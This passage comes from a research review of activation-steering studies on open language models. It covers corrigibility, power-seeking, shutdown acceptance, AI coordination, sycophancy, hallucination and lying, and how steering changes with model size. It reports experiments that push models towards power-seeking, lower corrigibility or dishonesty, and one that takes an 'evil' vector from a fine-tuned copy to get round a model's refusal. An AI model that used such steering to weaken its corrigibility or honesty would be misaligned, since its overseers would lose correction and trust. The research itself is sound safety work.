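The most informative of these results was for myopic reward. After fine-tuning towards long-term answers, the model gave the short-term letter a probability of 0.00, and adding the vector raised this only to 0.01. The same vector raised the score for its written answers from 0.92 to 6.00, close to the 6.16 that the copy with the opposite training reached when steered. Fine-tuning had fixed the model's choice of letter almost completely but did little to stop steering from changing what it wrote, so a developer who checked only the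 letters would have thought the training was robust to steering.

### A newer test with control vectors

Llama 2 is now an old model, and the founding study had no control vectors to show that the direction of the steering vector mattered. Raj addressed both problems in November 2026, testing the same seven behaviours in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

Raj fixed the layer and multiplier before the final test, using multipliers from −2 to 2 and allowing losses of at most 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on the three ability tests. This produced 109 combinations of model, behaviour, layer and multiplier. On the final questions, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.124 (95% confidence interval 0.105 to 0.144). Steering could aim to raise or lower a behaviour, so lowering corrigibility with a negative multiplier counts as a gain. At the 3-point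 limit, the confidence interval for the effect excluded zero in 48 of the 55 active settings.

The figures are reasonably consistent with the founding study. Across all seven behaviours and both directions, that study's results average 0.22 for Llama 2 7B and 0.13 for Llama 2 13B. Raj found a mean of 0.17 for the same 7B model. Some reduction is unsurprising, because the limits on ability loss rule out some of the stronger multipliers. Mistral 7B was similar at 0.16, but Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B averaged only 0.09 and 0.08. Results from Llama 2 alone would therefore have overstated the method's effect in two of the three newer models. These means also cover sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, so they are not estimates for corrigibility alone.

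Raj compared each steering vector with 20 vectors from each of three control methods. The first used random vectors of the same length. The second used the same questions but randomly swapped which answer in each pair counted as the matching one. The third used random vectors that disrupted the model as much as the steering vector did. All three had an average effect of about zero, which is strong evidence that the steering effect comes from the vector's direction and not just from disrupting the model.

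Individual comparisons were less clear. The real vector beat the 97.5th percentile of the random directions in 105 of 109 settings, but it beat the 97.5th percentile of the shuffled vectors in only 79. With 20 controls, that threshold is close to the best control. In Llama 3.1 8B, the real vector beat the shuffled vectors' threshold in just 17 of 32 settings.

This is probably because shuffling doesn't remove the behaviour's direction entirely. Every pair's difference contains some of that direction, and random swaps rarely cancel it exactly. Rescaling the shuffled vector to full length magnifies whatever remains. Some shuffled vectors may then push fairly hard towards the behaviour and others equally hard against it, so their average effect is zero even though some steer as well as the real vector. This makes shuffling a demanding control, and the weaker result for Llama 3.1 8B doesn't show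 that its vectors were meaningless.

### Power-seeking

Neither of these studies covered power-seeking. The best effect sizes come from *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026), which built CAA vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and a kind of self-awareness (a model's confidence that it is a capable text model). The table shows the probability of the matching answer before and after adding each vector at a multiplier of 1. The logit gains are approximate conversions.

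| | Power-seeking | Gain in logits | Corrigibility | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% → 76% | 0.7 | 89% → 98% | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% → 72% | 1.7 | 89% → 98% | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 40% → 54% | 0.6 | 92% → 96% | 0.7 |

Steering raised Llama's power-seeking and corrigibility by about the same amount in logits. In percentage points, power-seeking rose by 40, enough to reverse the model's usual answer, while corrigibility rose by only 9 because it had less room to rise before reaching the ceiling. In Qwen2.5 7B, the corrigibility vector had the larger effect. The logit conversions are rough near 100%, where a final figure of 97% instead of 98% would cut a gain of 1.8 logits to 1.4, but they are accurate enough to show that the percentages are misleading.

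Corrigibility scores are high before steering partly because of the questions used. Li and Kasneci used the version of the questions in which the proposed change would make the model more helpful, honest or harmless, and most models readily accept such a change. A model that accepts improvements to its goals may not accept the neutral changes in Panickssery and colleagues' questions.

These three dispositions were chosen because earlier work had found them the most steerable, so the results are closer to a best case than to a typical one.

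GPT-4o scored the models' free-text answers from 0 to 10. The power-seeking vector raised the average score by 1.10 in Qwen2.5 7B and 1.64 in Qwen2.5 14B, and the corrigibility vector raised Llama's average by 1.68. In one power-seeking example, a user offered to help the 7B Qwen model rule the world and spread welfare to everyone. Without steering, the model praised the vision and recommended transparency and expert advice, which scored 6. With the vector added, it called the offer an exciting opportunity and started listing economic policies, which scored 8. These two answers differed mostly in their enthusiasm about a hypothetical offer. With the vector subtracted, the model replied that its purpose was to assist, not to hold power, which scored 2.

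### Traits that a model already shows

The contrast between corrigibility and power-seeking raises the question of whether steering works mainly on traits that a model does not already show. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) studied this in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, using 53 traits and two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They used persona vectors, which are computed from whole replies instead of answer letters, and had gpt-oss-20b score free text from 0 to 100. The traits do not include corrigibility or power-seeking, but they do include related ones such as autonomy and opportunism.

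They called a trait "natural" if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points from it. A "steerable" trait started below 70 and gained at least 10. An "intractable" trait started low and stayed low, or gave no usable vector. Qwen3 8B had 28 steerable traits, 24 natural ones and 1 intractable one. The average gains varied widely between groups of traits:

| Group | Qwen3 8B | gpt-oss-20b |
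|---|---|---|
| General style and personality (19 traits) | 21.4 | 11.3 |
| Behaviour as a therapist (17) | 18.4 | 11.6 |
| Behaviour as a primary school teacher (8) | 8.1 | 3.7 |
| Behaviour as an agent carrying out tasks (9) | 3.8 | 2.4 |

All nine agent traits, including autonomy, were natural in both models. Traits that developers train against, or at least do not encourage, gained the most. Exaggeration gained 42 points in Qwen3 8B and 46 in gpt-oss-20b, and rudeness gained 41 in Qwen3 8B. A psychologist who had not seen the results judged which therapist traits were desirable, and these included every therapist trait that was natural in both models.

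The pattern is plausible, but the scoring scale produces part of it. A trait that starts at 90 can gain at most 10 points, so it cannot count as steerable however strongly the vector acts on it. Llama's results above show that the same logit gain can appear as 9 points or 40. A judge's scores have no exact equivalent of logits, so they can't be corrected the way answer-letter results can. The ceiling doesn't explain every result, since steering gpt-oss-20b towards humour made its answers 27 points *less* humorous.

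Zeng and colleagues tested only positive multipliers, so their results show that default traits are hard to increase but don't show whether they are hard to remove. Llama 2 7B gave corrigible answers a probability of 0.64 by default, and subtracting the steering vector cut this to 0.20. For safety, it may matter more that a good default is easy to remove than that it is hard to strengthen.

They also found that a suppressed trait can survive safety training. The usual method could not produce an "evil" vector for gpt-oss-20b, because the model refused to write the examples. So they took a vector from a public version fine-tuned to be less scrupulous and added it to the original model. The score for evil reached 62 out of 100 at the best layer, though individual answers varied greatly. Some still ended in refusal, after the model wrote in its reasoning that it was heading towards harmful content.

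Someone using steering for safety may want to change several dispositions at once. In Qwen3 8B, the vectors for all 171 pairs of the general traits were added together, each at full strength. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs, one dominated in 67, and both fell by more than 20 points in 40. All 40 of these failures involved two steerable traits. Some may have happened because the combined steering was too strong, not because the traits conflicted, since two perpendicular vectors of equal length add up to one about 1.4 times as long.

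The audit had no random or shuffled controls, and gpt-oss-20b graded both its own answers and Qwen's. When gpt-oss-20b graded a third model's answers, its scores followed a similar pattern to GPT-4.1 mini's for three traits, but this doesn't rule out bias when it grades itself.

### Is it the disposition that changes, or only the answer letter?

To produce the average gains above, a vector has to change the model's choices according to what the answers mean. If it only made the model prefer one letter, the effects would cancel out across the questions.

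A steering vector might still change something broader than the disposition it is named for. In the founding study, the corrigible answer is to consent to a change, the "survival instinct" answer is to consent to shutdown, and the power-seeking answer is often to accept an offer. A vector that made the model more agreeable could make all three answers more likely. One of Li and Kasneci's examples fits this explanation. When asked to consent to a new goal, the 7B Qwen model normally replied that it had no ability to consent. With the corrigibility vector added, it began with "Certainly!" and thanked the user for the improvement.

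Raj's data offer some evidence against a single shared cause. Raj steered each behaviour at a relative dose of 0.20 and measured the effect on the other six. At 42% of the way through the models, which is near the best steering layer for three of the four models, the other behaviours changed by an average of 0.036 in probability. At six other depths, they changed by 0.016 or less. If all the vectors mainly encoded agreeableness, these changes should have been larger. But an average over 42 pairings could hide a strong link between two behaviours, such as corrigibility and accepting shutdown.

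Comparing answer letters with free text is more informative. The changes below are from the founding study's 7B model, without fine-tuning, when the researchers added each vector at a multiplier of 1.

| | Change in letter probability | Change in free-text score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | +0.27 | +1.88 |
| Survival instinct | +0.28 | +0.91 |
| AI coordination | +0.45 | +0.68 |
| Myopic reward | −0.02 | +2.73 |

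The behaviours rank in almost opposite orders on the two measures. Steering for AI coordination changed the answer letters most and the text least. Asked whether it would join another AI in exploiting a security flaw, the model mostly stressed its ethical guidelines even at a multiplier of 2, and conceded only that such a situation might arise. Adding the myopic reward vector did not change the answer letters but had the largest effect on the text, so a weak letter result is not enough reason to discard a vector.

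The evidence that steering changes a disposition is strongest for corrigibility and weakest for AI coordination. For corrigibility, steering shifted both the models' answer letters and their written text in the same direction, in several models from different developers. But none of these researchers gave a steered model a task, interrupted it with a correction, and checked whether it complied.

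## How far does steering move sycophancy and honesty?

Steering can reduce sycophancy in models from several developers, but less predictably than it changes corrigibility. It can also make a model less willing to agree with true statements. Results for honesty vary even more. In one study, adding a vector at a single layer more than doubled one 7B model's honesty score but lowered another's.

### The weak early result

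Panickssery and colleagues' sycophancy vector had very little effect on two-choice questions. In Llama 2 13B Chat, the average probability of the sycophantic answer was 0.63 without steering, 0.56 after they subtracted the vector and 0.60 after they added it, so steering towards sycophancy made the model very slightly less sycophantic. Adding the vector also lowered the probability under a system prompt that encouraged sycophancy (from 0.67 to 0.63) and under one that discouraged it (from 0.60 to 0.57). These comparisons use the same 50 questions, so they are not independent evidence. A ceiling effect does not explain the lack of an increase, because 0.63 leaves plenty of room to rise.

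One possible cause is that Panickssery and colleagues produced the vector from a mix of two Anthropic question sets, one about language-processing research and one about politics. If the model represents deference to a researcher differently from deference to a voter, the averaged vector could point between the two and steer neither well.

However, a later study suggests that steering can work despite the mixture. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) built CAA vectors from about 2,000 pairs drawn from the same two sets and tested them on a third set about philosophy. Subtracting the vector lowered the logit difference by 0.88 in Gemma 2 27B and by 1.97 in Qwen 3 32B. The mixture might still have hurt steering in Llama 2, which is smaller and older.

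*THESIS-MoE* (2026) offers a different explanation. Because CAA's contrast pairs differ only in the answer, the vector may combine sycophancy with the model's representation of the answer it was made to give. The paper proposes keeping the answer fixed and comparing prompts with and without the user's opinion, which isolates the effect of that opinion.

The multiple-choice test may also have missed a real effect. Steering moved GPT-4's ratings of the Llama 2 models' free-form answers in the intended direction. When asked about eating only dessert at every meal, the 7B model called it "a great idea" with the vector added at a multiplier of 2, and advised a balanced diet with the vector subtracted. The effect of fine-tuning on the same sycophancy questions did not carry over to written answers.

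### Newer multiple-choice results

The most detailed recent test of CAA on sycophancy is in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* by Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), who steered three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on three datasets. One dataset pairs claims about language tasks, each with a correct answer, with a user's stated opinion. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic answers on that dataset, which positive multipliers should raise and negative ones should lower.

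| Multiplier (Gemma and Qwen / Llama) | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 / 20 | 64.6 | 73.2 | 85.2 |
| 120 / 5 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 88.9 |
| 80 / 1.5 | 51.7 | 75.6 | 88.9 |
| 0 | 61.0 | 74.4 | 86.4 |
| −80 / −1.5 | 52.4 | 75.6 | 86.4 |
| −180 / −20 | 51.0 | 76.8 | 67.9 |

Steering barely affected Qwen. In Llama, only the strongest subtraction had an effect, lowering sycophancy by about 18 percentage points. Steering affected Gemma most, but erratically. A multiplier of 80 lowered sycophancy, 120 raised it by 26 points, and at 180 most of that increase disappeared.

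Across all three datasets, the rank correlation between steering strength and behaviour averaged −0.12, where 1 or −1 would mean that behaviour always moved in one direction as strength increased. Steering too strongly probably explains part of this inconsistency. With the vector subtracted at full strength, 20% of Gemma's answers in the test above were neither honest nor sycophantic. On a second dataset, about user feedback, adding the vector at the highest strength raised that share to 54%. A narrower range of multipliers might have produced a more consistent trend, though it would not have helped with Qwen.

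Chen and colleagues' own method rescales the activations instead of adding a vector. The rescaling is strongest along 100 to 150 directions in which sycophantic and honest examples differ. The method's average correlation was 0.92, and its largest shifts averaged 15.4 points each way. These results suggest that sycophancy in these models can be controlled, but that adding a single vector controls it poorly.

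### Several behaviours under one name

"Sycophancy" covers at least three behaviours: repeating a user's opinions, giving up a correct answer when the user objects, and flattery. Anthropic's questions test the first. Vennemeyer and others found in 2025 that researchers can steer sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise independently, so one vector is unlikely to control everything people call sycophancy.

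*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) further divides agreement into agreement about facts and agreement about opinions. In the factual conversations, the user makes a false claim, the assistant corrects it, and the user pushes back. In the opinion conversations, the user states a strong view, the assistant stays neutral, and the user pushes back. The tested model then writes the next reply, which either gives in or holds firm.

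For each kind of sycophancy, Baez and colleagues collected 500 replies of each sort and built a vector from the difference in average activations. They then steered each kind with its own vector and with the other kind's vector. The table shows how many percentage points the rate of sycophantic replies moved across the range of multipliers. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning perpendicular.

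| | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of the two vectors | 0.84 | −0.11 |
| Factual sycophancy, own vector | 63 to 82 | 22 |
| Factual sycophancy, opinion vector | 63 to 82 | 11 |
| Opinion sycophancy, own vector | 63 to 82 | 59 |
| Opinion sycophancy, factual vector | 63 to 82 | 19 |

In Gemma, the two vectors are nearly interchangeable. In Llama, each vector works much better on its own kind of sycophancy, and factual sycophancy is hard to change with either. The models differ in both developer and size, so the comparison can't show which matters.

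Two vectors are the better choice when a model represents factual and opinion sycophancy separately. With one combined vector, Baez and colleagues could lower Llama's factual sycophancy to 11% and its opinion sycophancy to 14% without producing too many unclassifiable replies. With two vectors and separate multipliers, they reached 9% and 7%. Some improvement was likely anyway, because two multipliers give more settings to search, but halving the opinion rate is useful.

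How often a model gives up a correct answer may depend on the kind of pressure the user applies. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, challenged correct trivia answers from Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Qwen switched to a wrong answer 50% of the time when the user simply doubted it and 38% of the time when the user said the answer was upsetting. Llama switched 38% of the time when doubted and 52% of the time when the user was upset. A steering vector built and tested with one kind of pressure may therefore look better or worse than it would with another.

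In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied social sycophancy, an even broader category, by scoring whether replies validated the user, avoided being direct, or accepted the user's framing. They used a model to rewrite each reply in three steps towards sycophancy and three away from it, then steered Llama 3.1 8B using only the internal features that grew steadily across those steps. This reduced sycophancy more than steering with persona vectors or ordinary contrastive features. Their "neutral" starting replies already leaned sycophantic, so it can be a mistake to treat a chat model's default answers as neutral when building contrast pairs.

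### Does the vector reduce sycophancy, or all agreement?

Most tests check only whether a model agrees less with users who are wrong or who state an opinion. A vector that made the model disagree with everyone would pass these tests. Buchan (2026, *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*) checked for this by presenting both sides of 25 topics in separate conversations. For instance, one user says cats are better than dogs and another says the opposite, or one says the Earth is flat and another says it is round.

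Testing both sides also defines sycophancy more clearly. A model that agrees that books are better than films may have a stable preference, but if it also agrees that films are better than books, it is following the user. Llama 3 8B Instruct agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time on seven topics, including tea versus coffee and summer versus winter.

Buchan's steering vector was the average activation before the model disagreed minus the average before it agreed. With this vector added at a multiplier of 2:

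| | Agreement before steering | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|
| Topics where the model agreed with both sides | 93.2% | 88.9% |
| Well-established true statements | 95.7% | 14.3% |

The vector also made the model less willing to affirm facts, such as that the Earth is round and that vaccines do not cause autism. But sycophantic agreement fell more than factual agreement, even though both started at almost the same level. Converted roughly to logits, the falls are about 4.8 and 1.6, so the vector acted about three times as strongly on sycophantic agreement. The percentages make it look more selective than that because agreement started near the ceiling.

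The selectivity seems to depend on the vector's direction. In a control on some of the items, random vectors produced a gap of 7 percentage points between the two groups, compared with 75 for the real vector. Buchan could also predict the effect on a topic from the lower of the model's two agreement rates before steering, with a correlation of 0.88 on the original topics and 0.84 on 12 new ones. Steering apparently removes shallow agreement, which the model would give to either side, easily.

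This result comes from only one small model. Buchan's vector worked poorly in a second, Mistral 7B, where it cut sycophantic agreement from 96% to 85%, too little for a meaningful test of selectivity.

The result also depended heavily on the prompt. Buchan's main prompt asked the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation. With a neutral prompt, the model agreed on the sycophantic topics 5% of the time before any steering, so rewording the prompt reduced agreement more than the vector did. With the same neutral prompt, adding the vector at a multiplier of 1 cut agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%. A developer who left this vector on permanently could therefore make the model agree less with true statements in conversations where there was no sycophancy to remove.

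Buchan suggests that the casual setting partly protects agreement with true statements, since the same vector lowered it by only 3% there. This seems uncertain, because such agreement was 78% in a separate sweep with the casual prompt and the same multiplier.

Kelkar and colleagues found no comparable loss in a larger model, but their test was smaller and more lenient. They gave Qwen 3 32B eight true claims and eight false ones. The correct fact appeared in all 16 replies, both with the CAA vector subtracted and without steering. An AI reviewer graded the replies without being blinded to which were steered. It checked for the correct fact, not for agreement, so a reply could hedge or object to a true claim and still pass. The two results are compatible, because steering may make a model less likely to say "yes" without making it less likely to state the correct fact.

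### Ready-made role vectors compared with CAA

If CAA's sycophancy vector partly encodes general disagreement, a vector for a generally critical character might work as well. Kelkar and colleagues tested this with vectors from a public library released by Lu and others in 2026. Each vector is the model's average activation while it plays a role, minus its average while it acts as its normal self. No sycophancy data went into making the vectors, but Kelkar and colleagues tuned each one's strength on sycophancy questions.

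The table shows the change in the logit difference, followed by the change in the percentage of sycophantic answers. Before steering, 59.7% of Gemma's answers and 84% of Qwen's were sycophantic.

| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| CAA | −0.88 (−8.9 points) | −1.97 (−20.9 points) |
| Skeptic | −0.71 (−9.6) | −1.82 (−18.1) |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 (−8.7) | −2.27 (−16.6) |
| Judge | −0.56 (−9.3) | −1.70 (−4.4) |
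| Random vectors, at the roles' strength | −0.15 (+3.0) | −0.76 (−1.6) |

On average, the three roles achieved 68% of CAA's logit reduction in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. The Gemma result is more convincing because CAA's effect there is about four standard deviations beyond that of random vectors of the same strength. The gap is only about one standard deviation in Qwen, because random vectors also reduced sycophancy and their effects varied widely. Some of the apparent success of both CAA and the roles in Qwen may therefore come from disturbing the model rather than from the direction of the vector.

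The role vectors are nearly perpendicular to the CAA vector, with absolute cosine similarities below 0.17. Two vectors can therefore have similar effects on behaviour without pointing the same way, perhaps because later layers turn both into the same change in the output. For the same reason, the low similarity that Baez and colleagues found in Llama doesn't show that their vectors act independently, and each vector did slightly change the other kind of sycophancy.

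A role's name does not reliably indicate how its vector will affect sycophancy. Adding the Scientist and Contrarian vectors reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen it fell when they were subtracted. Kelkar and colleagues left these two roles out of the averages above, which makes critical roles look more consistent than they are. Agreeable roles such as Peacekeeper did not reliably increase sycophancy.

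Persona vectors for sycophancy seem to work well in written answers. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) subtracted such vectors in Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. At the strongest setting, sycophancy scores fell below 6% in all three models, and the text stayed coherent. However, the scores were low to begin with, so there was little sycophancy to remove. No study in this report compares persona vectors for sycophancy with CAA on the same questions.

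### Where in the model sycophancy steers best

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, found that the residual stream, where CAA adds its vector, may be the wrong place to steer a model away from abandoning correct answers when a user doubts them. They asked Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B questions from TruthfulQA, then replied, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" The table gives the percentage of correct answers that became incorrect.

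| | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Steering selected attention heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Steering the residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |
| Steering the MLP (the second step in a layer) | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Random direction in the attention heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |

Steering a small set of attention heads in the middle layers clearly worked best. In Llama, it halved how often the model switched its answer, while steering the residual stream did no better than steering the heads in a random direction. The selected heads attend strongly to the words in which the user expresses doubt, so changing their output may weaken the effect of that doubt on the next answer. In the residual stream, the same signal is mixed with the output of every other component.

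Genadi and colleagues took their directions from linear classifiers, so their work doesn't directly test CAA. Their classifier on Gemma's residual stream reached 99.6% accuracy, but steering with its direction had little effect, which shows that a direction can detect a behaviour well and still do little to cause it. The average difference in activations at the same layer might have worked better.

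In models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, Aamir and Bin Adil recorded the residual stream just before the model replied to a user's objection, and tested whether the average difference predicted whether the model would give in. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.81 in Qwen on the pilot examples used to compute it, but close to 0.5 on held-out questions. With a larger sample, the best held-out scores were 0.58 in Qwen and 0.55 in Llama. They had decided in advance to try steering only if the score reached 0.70, so they never tested whether these directions steer the models.

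Baez and colleagues steered 8B and 12B models successfully, but this is weak evidence that only larger models have a sycophancy direction. They built their vectors from activations at the end of the reply, after the model had already given in or held firm, where a difference is much easier to find. The clearer lesson is that 26 examples of each outcome are too few when each activation has over 1,500 numbers, because an average difference will then separate almost any two groups, even meaningless ones.

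### Hallucination and truthfulness

Honesty research also groups together giving true answers, not making things up, and not lying. Steering could improve any one of these without changing the others.

Hallucination moved much more than sycophancy in the founding study. In Llama 2 13B, the average probability of the made-up answer was 0.54 without steering, 0.78 with the hallucination vector added and 0.42 with it subtracted. Adding the vector raised the probability by about 1.1 logits, while subtracting it, as a developer would want to do, lowered it by only about 0.5. A system prompt against hallucination lowered the probability to 0.47. Combining the prompt with subtraction lowered it to 0.42, the same as subtraction alone.

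Persona vectors can reduce hallucination further in newer models, but sometimes make the answers much less coherent. Tang and colleagues reduced hallucination to below 6% in all three of their models, but in Llama 3.1 8B the coherence score fell to 40%. Garbled answers contain few convincing fabrications, so part of that model's reduction is probably not an improvement.

Steering for truthfulness seems mostly to strengthen correct answers that a model already favours. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared directions specific to one domain of knowledge with a general direction that separates true from false across domains. Most of the specific directions made answers more truthful, but the general direction made them less truthful. The effects were largest on questions where the model already favoured the correct answer and minimal where it favoured the wrong one, so steering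 rarely corrected mistakes.

More elaborate methods also produce moderate gains. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) uses control theory to steer activations, which raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers by about 17% in Llama 3 8B. More than 96% of the answers remained informative, which matters because a model can score well on truthfulness alone by declining to answer.

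Steering a model to be more truthful does not necessarily make it less sycophantic. When Genadi and colleagues steered Gemma 3 4B along a truthfulness direction, its answers became more accurate both before and after the user objected, but it abandoned correct answers about as often as before. Steering along the sycophancy direction made it abandon correct answers less often and had little effect on accuracy.

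### Willingness to lie

Researchers who want to steer lying need examples in which the model can give the correct answer but gives a false one. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) used 200 pairs of instructions, such as describing the capital of France factually and describing it while intentionally stating that it is Berlin. These pairs separate lying from ignorance, but a vector built from them may partly encode following an instruction to say something false. A model might not rely on the same direction when it lies to protect itself or to please a user.

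The MASK benchmark comes closer to the behaviour that matters. It asks a model a question neutrally to find out what it believes, then puts it under pressure to say something else, and checks whether the two answers agree. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, used it on seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They compared steering at one layer with spreading the push over many layers, strongest in the middle and weaker towards both ends. These are the honesty scores for three of the models:

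| | No steering | One layer | Spread over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |

Steering at one layer, as CAA does, gave the best result in the table and the two worst. Góral and colleagues had tuned the layer and strength for each model on a quarter of the benchmark, so careless settings don't explain the failures. Spreading the steering across layers was more dependable, beating both alternatives in six of the seven models and raising Llama 3.1 8B's score from 20.8 to 38.0. The steered models still often contradicted their own beliefs.

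Góral and colleagues steered along the main axis on which the differences between honest and dishonest examples varied, whereas CAA uses the average difference. Their Qwen results therefore show that single-layer steering can backfire, but not that CAA would have.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) steers Qwen3.6 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model in these honesty studies. In its tests, a system prompt tells the model that it made a particular mistake in an earlier session, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and instructs it to deflect questions. The affected user then asks what happened, and an answer that leaves out the mistake counts as dishonest.

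The vector came from only 50 such scenarios and pointed in nearly the same direction as a CAA vector would. On 112 new scenarios, steering brought the 70B model's honesty score to between 62 and 77 out of 100, depending on the method, with coherence scores of 87 to 89. Steering overcame an explicit instruction to be dishonest, whereas in Llama 2 13B an opposing prompt cancelled most of the corrigibility vector's effect.

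Herbster and colleagues tested three steering methods. The first adds a fixed vector to every token's activation. The other two measure how far each activation lies along the honesty direction and change only those on the dishonest side of a boundary. One moves these activations to a set point on the honest side, and the other reflects them across the boundary, so strongly dishonest activations move furthest. All three methods restored much of the model's honesty, and the two selective ones did less damage to its other abilities.

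## Does steering work less well on larger models?

At a fixed multiplier, larger models often respond less to steering. It is much less clear whether the best achievable effect also shrinks with size. In some comparisons it declined, but something other than size could plausibly explain each decline. In others it showed no trend or rose slightly.

### A decline on refusal in Llama 2

Ali and colleagues make the most direct claim that steering works less well on larger models. They used CAA to steer refusal in the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2 Chat. Each question gave the model a harmful request, such as help with stealing money, and offered one answer that refused and one that complied. They built a vector for every layer, added or subtracted it at that layer alone, and measured how much the share of refusals changed. They scored each model by its largest change at any layer.

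These peak effects fell with size. Ali and colleagues summarised them with a curve in which x is the number of parameters in billions and y is the peak effect as a proportion of answers:

$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x}$$

| Model | Peak effect on the curve | Fall from the previous size |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.208 | |
| 13B | 0.091 | 0.117 |
| 70B | 0.081 | 0.010 |

About 92% of the fall in steering's effect occurs between 7B and 13B. From 13B to 70B, a more than fivefold increase in size, the effect drops by only one percentage point. On a test of 50 questions, the number Panickssery and colleagues used, that would be half an answer. So the results mostly show that the 7B model responded more than the 13B and 70B models, rather than that steering gets steadily worse with size.

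The formula adds no evidence beyond the three data points, because Ali and colleagues fitted its three adjustable constants to them. A curve like this can pass through any three values that drop quickly and then level off, so a good fit doesn't show whether the decline is exponential or where a fourth model would land. For a 1B model, which is below the fitted range, the formula predicts an effect of 1.66, meaning that steering would change an impossible 166% of the answers. Above 70B, it predicts that the effect never falls below about 8 points, but that figure depends almost entirely on the single 70B result.

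The experiment also tested only one behaviour, at one fixed steering strength in each direction. It counted how many answers flipped, so a lower count could mean either that steering shifted the model's preferences less or that the model already preferred its original answers by a wider margin.

Picking the best layer for each model may favour deeper models, because they have more layers to choose from. Llama 2 70B has 80 layers, while the 7B version has 32. This bias can't have caused the decline in steering's effect on larger models, and it may have hidden some of it.

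### The same peak at a larger multiplier

Hao and colleagues varied steering strength as well as model size. They steered Llama 3 8B and 70B Instruct on personality traits, political bias and several safety-related dispositions, including honesty, corrigibility and power-seeking. They first tried every layer at multipliers of 1 and −1, and chose layer 15 in the 8B model and layer 29 in the 70B model. They then tried multipliers from −10 to 10, which gave the stretched curve described earlier. The effect peaked at the same height in both models, but at a multiplier of about 2 in the 8B model and about 6 in the 70B model.

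This could reconcile the two papers. If Hao and colleagues' 70B curve is their 8B curve stretched threefold along the multiplier axis, a multiplier of 1 has the same effect on the 70B model as a multiplier of one third has on the 8B model. Where the response is roughly linear, the 70B model would then show a third of the 8B model's effect at the same multiplier. On Ali and colleagues' curve, the effect at 70B is about two fifths of the effect at 7B. So someone who tested Hao and colleagues' two models only at a multiplier of 1 could have reported a similar decline, even though the models' peak effects were equal.

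The match is suggestive, but the studies used different generations of Llama and different behaviours. The 13B result also fits this explanation poorly, because if sensitivity to a given multiplier fell smoothly with size, most of the drop should have come between 13B and 70B, where most of the growth is. The relative dose may instead have changed irregularly, as it did in the Qwen3 models that Wu and colleagues measured. Repeating the Llama 2 experiment with larger multipliers, which Ali and colleagues list as a next step, would test the explanation directly.

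The equal peaks are also limited evidence because they are averages over all the behaviours. The best effect differed a lot between behaviours, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points in the 8B model and 9.5 in the 70B model. Corrigibility, for example, could have become harder to steer and honesty easier without changing the average.

The peaks may understate what steering can do in the larger model. Hao and colleagues chose the layer using multipliers of 1 and −1, which steer the 70B model only weakly, and a different layer might have worked better at a multiplier of 6. The ceiling problem could also hide a stronger effect on the 70B model, because if that model started nearer the ceiling, an equal gain in points would mean a larger shift in logits.

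### Two sizes of OLMo-2

In a newer comparison, steering worked better on the smaller model. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, steered the 7B and 32B versions of OLMo-2, an open model family. They wanted bad answers to train classifiers that detect them. Their four targets were sycophancy, hallucination, toxicity and unfaithfulness (contradicting or going beyond a document the model was given).

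For each target, they built vectors in four ways, including CAA and a version of CAA that rescales the vector to length 1. Each vector came from 128 contrast pairs. They added the vectors at every layer and tested ten strengths on 100 prompts per target, with replies of up to 256 tokens.

Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how strongly each reply showed the target behaviour, a measure called success. A separate model scored coherence, and a formula scored vocabulary variety. The joint score is the harmonic mean of these three scores. The 7B model had a higher average joint score than the 32B model in 14 of the 16 combinations of target and method. The difference was statistically significant in 10 combinations, with 8 favouring the 7B model and 2 favouring the 32B model.

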